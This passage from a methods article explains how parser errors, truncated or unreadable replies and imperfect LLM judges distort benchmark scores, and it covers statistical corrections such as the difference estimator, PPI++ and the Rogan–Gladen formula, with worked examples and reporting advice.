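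The researchers found the problem by extracting about 93,000 ratings and 96,000 choices again from the stored replies. The parser had misread 25 of Grok's 2,400 ratings in one part of the study. An automatic check for ratings outside the permitted range of −50 to +50 could have caught 11 of them. The other 14 were within the range but were not the ratings the model had given. The researchers corrected all 25 from the stored text.

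A range check is even less useful on a true/false test, because a misread verdict is usually still a valid label. Extracting the answers again with a second rule is more useful, but if both rules misread a reply in the same way, they will produce the same wrong label. Replies that the two rules label differently are worth adding to the random sample, but they can't replace it.

These audits show that parsing error can be negligible or can account for most of the reported errors. Parser faults accounted for 2 of the 500 errors that Huang and colleagues examined and for two-thirds of those that the script reported in six of Deng's runs. Readers could not have seen this difference from the scores alone. Deng's script reported 80 percent for the model without steering, and a reader could have believed that the model got a fifth of the problems wrong. An audit that finds no parsing errors on one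 test also does not show that another test is free of them, since the same extraction method made no errors on some tests in the chatbot study and ten on TruthfulQA. The problem can also return with a new model, as it did when Grok put its answer first.

### Disputed causes

Two testers can agree on what happened to a reply and still disagree about whether the model should lose the point. Truncation is the most common example. Srivastava and colleagues found that a reasoning model's accuracy fell from 72 to 44 percent when they limited its replies to 1,024 tokens. A tester who needs short answers would count that as a real failure, while one who wants to know whether the model can do arithmetic would blame the limit.

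Deng counted truncated replies as errors, and this decision produced the study's apparent improvement in accuracy. Without steering, the model solved 46 problems, got 1 wrong and ran out of tokens on 3. With the full method, it solved 49, got 1 wrong and finished every reply.

| Treatment of truncated replies | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 46/50 = 92% | 49/50 = 98% |
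| Leave out | 46/47 = 98% | 49/50 = 98% |

There is a good argument for Deng's choice. The limit was 8,000 tokens, which is generous for grade-school math. Deng also checked the reasoning in the three truncated replies, and none of them contained the right number at least three times. The model had apparently gone wrong, rather than found the answer and run out of room to write it down. When the limit is tighter, a tester can rerun the truncated items with a higher limit to see whether the model gives a verdict.

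Replies that contradict themselves are harder to classify. If a model writes "True" and then "Correction: this is false," it has withdrawn its first answer, so its committed answer is "false". A reply that asserts both labels without a correction has no committed answer.

In Epstein's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave two replies of the first kind, each with a complete answer in the required format followed by a second answer that corrected it. Epstein left both out as unreadable. One answered a plain question, and without it Sonnet scored 74.3 percent on those questions. The score would be 73.7 percent if the reply were counted as wrong, or 74.5 percent if the second answer were accepted and was right. The choice hardly matters here, but it would for a model that often corrects itself.

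Replies that never reach a verdict raise a similar question. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical notation and to construct counterexamples, hoping this would help it judge which conclusions follow from a set of premises. Its accuracy on that task fell from 36.7 to 21.3 percent. Before the training, 97.3 percent of its replies had selected a conclusion, and afterward only 61.0 percent did. Accuracy among the replies that made a selection barely changed:

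before: 0.973 × 0.377 = 0.367

after: 0.610 × 0.350 = 0.213

Most of the loss therefore came from replies that never chose an answer. They often repeated the list of conclusions or the same steps of a proof. For a user, the model had become worse at the task. But the result is only weak evidence that it had become worse at judging arguments, as the score seemed to show. The comparison is imperfect because the problems on which the trained model still chose an answer may have been easier than the rest.

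Testers should decide how to treat each cause before they read the sample, so that the results can't influence the decision. They should also publish how many replies they assigned to each cause.

Few people would count a failed call as a model error, but excluding failed calls can also mislead if there are many. Epstein dropped Qwen 3.8 27B from the results because 67 of its 284 replies were empty, and the questions it did answer might not have been typical.

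## How should the score be corrected, and how uncertain is it?

An audit shows how often the scoring program went wrong in a sample of replies. To correct the score for the whole test, the tester must apply that error rate to replies nobody has checked, which makes the corrected score uncertain. Unreadable replies are the simplest case, because their number alone limits how much they can change the score.

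### Bounds for unreadable replies

If the parser finds an answer in m of n replies, and k of those answers match the gold label, the model's accuracy lies between k / n (if all the unreadable replies are wrong) and (k + n − m) / n (if they are all right). The distance between these bounds is the non-compliance rate, (n − m) / n.

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested whether models notice when someone changes a number in a claim. They gave each model a claim and a text containing the evidence, and asked for a true/false label in a fixed format. In one part of the test, they altered numbers in true Spanish claims to make 717 false ones. Qwen3-8B, with no extra training, gave no readable verdict on 542 of these (75.6 percent). It was right on 129 of the other 175, or 73.71 percent. Its accuracy on all 717 claims would be 129 / 717 = 17.99 percent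 if every unreadable reply counted as wrong, and (129 + 542) / 717 = 93.6 percent if every one counted as right.

The researchers then trained the same model on claims with altered numbers. The trained version gave a readable verdict every time and was right on 97.1 percent of the 717 claims. This is above the untrained model's upper bound, so the trained model did better on these claims even if all the unreadable replies were correct. The bounds don't show which version did better on the full Spanish set or on AVeriTeC, a set of English claims.

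| Claims | No readable verdict (%) | Accuracy on readable replies (%) | Lower bound (%) | Upper bound (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 717 Spanish claims changed from true to false | 75.6 | 73.7 | 18.0 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| All 16,460 Spanish claims | 44.8 | 96.4 | 53.3 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| 750 AVeriTeC claims | 37.5 | 95.3 | 59.6 | 97.1 | 93.2 |

Aarnes and Setty remark that the untrained model's true accuracy on the 717 claims lies between 17.99 and 73.71 percent. Let u be the non-compliance rate. Then

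accuracy = (1 − u) × accuracy on readable replies + u × accuracy on unreadable replies

This is at most 73.71 percent only if the unreadable replies were no more accurate than the readable ones, and another result in the same study shows that they can be more accurate. The researchers gave the untrained model a longer prompt with examples of mismatched numbers and tested it on 6,175 English claims. The strict parser rejected 3,599 replies, usually because the model had written an explanation around its label. A looser parser, which took the first label anywhere in the reply, could read all but 115 of these, and accuracy on the readable replies rose from 85.68 to 90.17 percent, so about 93.5 percent of the recovered replies were right. Accuracy on all 6,175 claims was therefore at least 88.5 percent, higher than the 85.68 percent measured with the strict parser.

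With the looser parser, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 78.5 percent on claims changed from true to false, but fell from 79.1 to 71.5 percent on altered claims that were still true. The 717 Spanish claims had all been changed from true to false, so the untrained model's accuracy on them could well be above 73.71 percent. But the claims it did not answer readably were probably harder, which is some evidence against this. Across the full Spanish set, the trained model was right on only about 95.6 percent of those claims, compared with 98.8 percent of the rest. Without reading the replies, the only safe conclusion is that the untrained model's accuracy is between 18.0 and 93.6 percent.

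### Worst-case recoding

Testers can apply the same idea to results other than accuracy by giving unreadable replies unfavorable values and recalculating. In Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, three copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions. Models that readily changed their answers when challenged beforehand were also more likely to abandon a correct majority answer during the debate, with a rank correlation of 0.860 across 14 models. The program had counted an unreadable reply to a challenge as no change. When the researchers counted such replies as changes for the models added later, the correlation was 0.843.

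To test whether one model really beats another, a tester should compare the lower bound on the leader's score with the upper bound on the other model's score, because recoding every unreadable reply in the same direction isn't always the worst case.

Li and colleagues also tried removing the parser's fallback rule of taking the last valid letter in a reply. The stricter parser could classify only 957 of the 1,620 debates, and the classification changed for 55 of those. This check provides little evidence about the other 663.

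Counting unreadable replies as wrong can also create false differences between subjects. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, examined whether a difficult exam measures separate abilities in different subjects. Their parser found no answer in 8.2 percent of replies, mostly because of empty outputs and failed calls. For several models, these failures were concentrated in particular subjects, so scoring them as wrong could have made a model look weak in those subjects. They limited their main analysis to the 29 models with answers to at least 95 percent of the questions. A true/false test that reports scores by topic therefore also needs a non-compliance rate for each topic.

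### Correcting a score from a random audit

The bounds assume that the parser reads the remaining replies correctly. A random audit doesn't need that assumption, because it measures the parser's mistakes directly. For each audited reply, let d be 1 if the program over-credited it, −1 if the program under-credited it, and 0 if the score was right. The difference estimator is

corrected score = extraction-based accuracy on all replies − average of d on the audited replies

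Suppose a program scores 1,000 replies at 72 percent, and readers audit a random 200. They find 28 over-credits and 8 under-credits, so the average of d is (28 − 8) / 200 = 0.10, and the corrected score is 62 percent. Another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies between samples:

standard error = √{[(28 + 8) / 200 − 0.10²] / 200} = √(0.17 / 200) = 0.029

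A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 56 to 68 percent. Halving its width would take four times as many audited replies.

The 200 replies are a fifth of the 1,000, but this calculation treats them as a tiny part of a much larger set. Correcting for this gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for these 1,000 replies. For conclusions about other claims of the same kind, the standard error is about 3.0 points, because the choice of claims adds uncertainty.

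The tester could also ignore the program's scores and report the share of the 200 audited replies that asserted the gold label. That estimate would have a standard error of 3.4 points by the same simple calculation. Matching the difference estimator's 2.9 points would take about 277 audited replies, so using the program's scores means the readers have about 77 fewer replies to audit.

The formula fails when the audit finds no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If 1.5 percent of all replies were wrongly scored, a random sample of 200 would miss them all about 5 percent of the time. An audit that finds no errors in 200 replies is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

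If the tester sampled replies scored correct and replies scored wrong at different rates, each group needs its own calculation. Let C be the share of all replies scored correct, o the share of audited replies in that group that were over-credited, and w the share of audited replies scored wrong that were under-credited. Then

corrected score = C(1 − o) + (1 − C)w

With 100 audited replies from each group, 19 over-credits and 14 under-credits would give 0.72 × 0.81 + 0.28 × 0.14 = 62.2 percent.

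### Prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine a few careful measurements with many automated predictions. In a true/false test, the readers' labels are the measurements and the program's scores are the predictions. The predictions can also come from an LLM judge that reads every reply. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

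They can even make it less precise than the audit alone. For example, the parser with 14 over-credits and 14 under-credits per 100 replies gives a score of 62 percent, which is right on average because the errors cancel out. But with an audit of 200 replies, the difference estimator has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the readers' labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions. For a true/false test, the estimate is

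corrected score = A + λ(P − Pₐ)

Here A is the share of audited replies that asserted the gold label, P is the program's score on all replies, and Pₐ is its score on the audited ones. The estimate uses only the readers' labels when λ = 0 and is the difference estimator when λ = 1. The method uses the λ with the smallest estimated standard error. In the example with 28 over-credits and 8 under-credits, the best λ is about 0.66 and the standard error drops from 2.9 to 2.7 points. For the parser whose errors cancel out, the best λ is about 0.41 and the standard error is 3.1 points, smaller than with λ = 0 or λ = 1.

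These methods require predictions that don't depend on the audited labels, so a tester who improves the parser after reading the audited replies needs a fresh sample to correct the new score. The tester also has to fix the sampling plan in advance. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Someone who finds several errors on one topic and then audits more replies on that topic breaks this assumption and needs a special version of the method that allows it.

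### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An older method comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and they gave a correction. It uses two rates, defined here for a true/false test:

- Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of replies asserting the gold label that the program scores as correct.
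- Specificity, q₀, is the share of all other replies that the program scores as wrong.

Let θ be semantic agreement and p the program's score. The program gives points to a share q₁ of the replies that deserve them and a share 1 − q₀ of the replies that don't:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the earlier table of 100 replies, 62 asserted the gold label and the program scored 58 of them correct, so q₁ = 58/62 = 0.935. It scored 24 of the other 38 as wrong, so q₀ = 24/38 = 0.632. With a score of 0.72,

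θ = (0.72 + 0.632 − 1) / (0.632 + 0.935 − 1) = 0.352 / 0.567 = 0.62

This matches the table's semantic agreement, as it must, because all three inputs come from the same table.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that gives points to replies that don't deserve them as often as to replies that do. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. If the 200 audited replies are separate from the 1,000 scored ones, the variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, gives a standard error of 5.1 points with the rates above. The difference estimator's standard error would be 3.2 points.

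Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than the difference estimator in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on real data, in which people had chosen between replies from Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. Two LLM judges chose between the same replies, and the researchers used the human labels for only a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90 percent confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the difference estimator, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

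The correction can also give an impossible negative score, which happens when the program's score is below 1 − q₀. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. One of its specificity estimates rested on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers had confirmed 23. The formula then gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. A parser that recognized none of a model's correct verdicts would cause the same problem. The difference estimator would still work, because the under-credits would show up in the audit.

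### Error rates borrowed from another model

The main advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that a tester could measure sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues recommend it because it stays correct when the audited replies and the test replies differ in accuracy, as long as both rates stay the same. If a second model asserts the gold label 80 percent of the time and the program's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the program will score that model at 82.2 percent. Rogan–Gladen with the old rates gives the correct 80 percent, while subtracting the first model's 10-point correction gives 72.2 percent.

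In a true/false test, however, those rates often depend on the model. The specificity of 0.632 combines two kinds of wrong reply, and the program gave points to 13 of the 20 that were uncommitted but only 1 of the 18 that asserted the wrong label. Suppose a second model also asserts the gold label 62 percent of the time but always commits to an answer. If the program treats each kind of reply as before, this model will score about 60 percent. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the first model's rates then lowers the score to 41 percent, which is 21 points below the correct 62 percent.

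*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real replies and LLM judges. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and math questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. On the biology questions, the judge's J was 0.094 for Gemma's replies and 0.382 for Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

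| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Math (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores without correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

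With shared error rates, the correction made both comparisons worse. In biology, it put Gemma far behind with apparent confidence, although Gemma was actually ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that no method fully succeeds with a judge this poor. In math, shared rates produced a false lead for Qwen even though the judge's J was not clearly different for the two models (0.397 and 0.516).

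Testers should therefore audit a random sample from every model and use the difference estimator or PPI++. Sharing error rates across models could save labels, but testers would first have to show that the rates are the same for each model, which also requires labels from each one. Fiedler points out that this reduces the number of labels saved, although later tests of the same models could still benefit.

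A judge also has to be quite accurate before the Rogan–Gladen correction is worth using. Lee and colleagues compared the correction with averaging the human labels. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on right and wrong replies must be right at least 85 percent of the time, even if it scores an unlimited number of replies. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

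### Intervals that include every source of error

Any interval for a Rogan–Gladen correction has to reflect uncertainty in both the score and the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automatic judge to find similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. Measured against human labels, the judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The study then ran a bootstrap of 10,000 rounds to account for both kinds of uncertainty. Each round drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, drew new values for the two rates, and recalculated the corrected result. The middle 95 percent of these results formed the interval.

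The program drew whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other. When a true/false test contains several versions of a claim, a bootstrap should likewise draw the original claims and include every version of each. Aarnes and Setty's 717 altered claims came from at most 200 true ones, so treating them as independent would make an interval too narrow.

### Asking the judge several times

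An LLM judge can give different verdicts when it reads the same reply twice. A latent-class model uses this variation to estimate the judge's error rates, without any human labels. It treats the true label as hidden. Suppose the judge accepts a right reply with probability 1 − ε₁ and a wrong one with probability ε₀. If it reads each reply N times, the number of acceptances, k, follows a mixture of two binomial distributions (the distribution of heads in N coin tosses):

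k ~ θ Bin(N, 1 − ε₁) + (1 − θ) Bin(N, ε₀)

If the judge reads each reply at least three times, we can estimate the share of right replies (θ) and the judge's two error rates from how many times it accepts each reply. This assumes that the judge accepts right replies more often than wrong ones, and that its readings of a reply are independent given the true label, like separate tosses of the same coin.

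Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, show that the independence assumption fails badly. They had seven open models judge 250 replies against reference answers, ten times each under three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. On the 150 replies that were about half right and half wrong, the correlation ρ between two verdicts on the same reply was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent readings that N correlated ones are worth is

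N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten readings therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A judge that mistakes "I know of no good evidence either way" for "false" will probably do so every time. Under the simple model, this consistency counts as evidence of accuracy. The model underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and its 95 percent intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

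Zhang and Martinez's version lets each reply have its own acceptance probability and estimates ρ along with the other unknowns, which generally takes at least five readings per reply. On the same 150 replies, its 95 percent intervals for the share of right replies and for the false acceptance rate contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, which is far better but still slightly too low.

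Unlike the difference estimator, the model can also estimate the probability that each reply is right, which could help a tester choose replies to recheck. But its results depend on assumptions about how the judge errs, and it works poorly when the judge can barely tell right replies from wrong ones. In that case, some human labels improve the estimate of the overall share but not the classification of individual replies. Zhang and Martinez note that methods such as prediction-powered inference require fewer assumptions if a random audit is available and the tester needs only a corrected score. Repeated readings don't help with an ordinary parser, which gives the same answer every time.

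### What to publish

The table shows a report for the invented test of 1,000 replies. It adds that the parser found no answer in 200 replies and the fallback scored 130 of those as correct. The other 800 replies earned 590 points, so the bounds are 590 / 1,000 and (590 + 200) / 1,000.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Extraction-based accuracy | 72% |
| Semantic agreement, estimated from the audit | 62% (95% interval 56 to 68%) |
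| Non-compliance rate | 20% |
| Over-credit | 14% (28 of 200 audited replies) |
| Under-credit | 4% (8 of 200 audited replies) |
| Accuracy if all unreadable replies were wrong or all were right | 59% to 79% |

The bounds in the last row reflect a different kind of uncertainty from the interval in the second row. A larger audit would narrow the interval but leave the bounds unchanged. The bounds are also calculated by accepting the parser's reading of the other 800 replies, so semantic agreement can lie outside them if the parser misreads many of those replies.

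The tester should state how the program scores unreadable replies, how the auditors chose their sample, and which correction the tester used. Fiedler says anyone correcting an LLM judge's scores should also publish its sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and state whether the models shared error rates. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result.

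Each model needs its own row of results, and each comparison between models needs its own interval. If two models' corrected scores each have a standard error of 2.9 points, from separate audits of 200 replies, the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.9²) = 4.1 points. A lead of less than about 8 points could then be due to chance in which replies were audited, even if the uncorrected scores come from thousands of claims.
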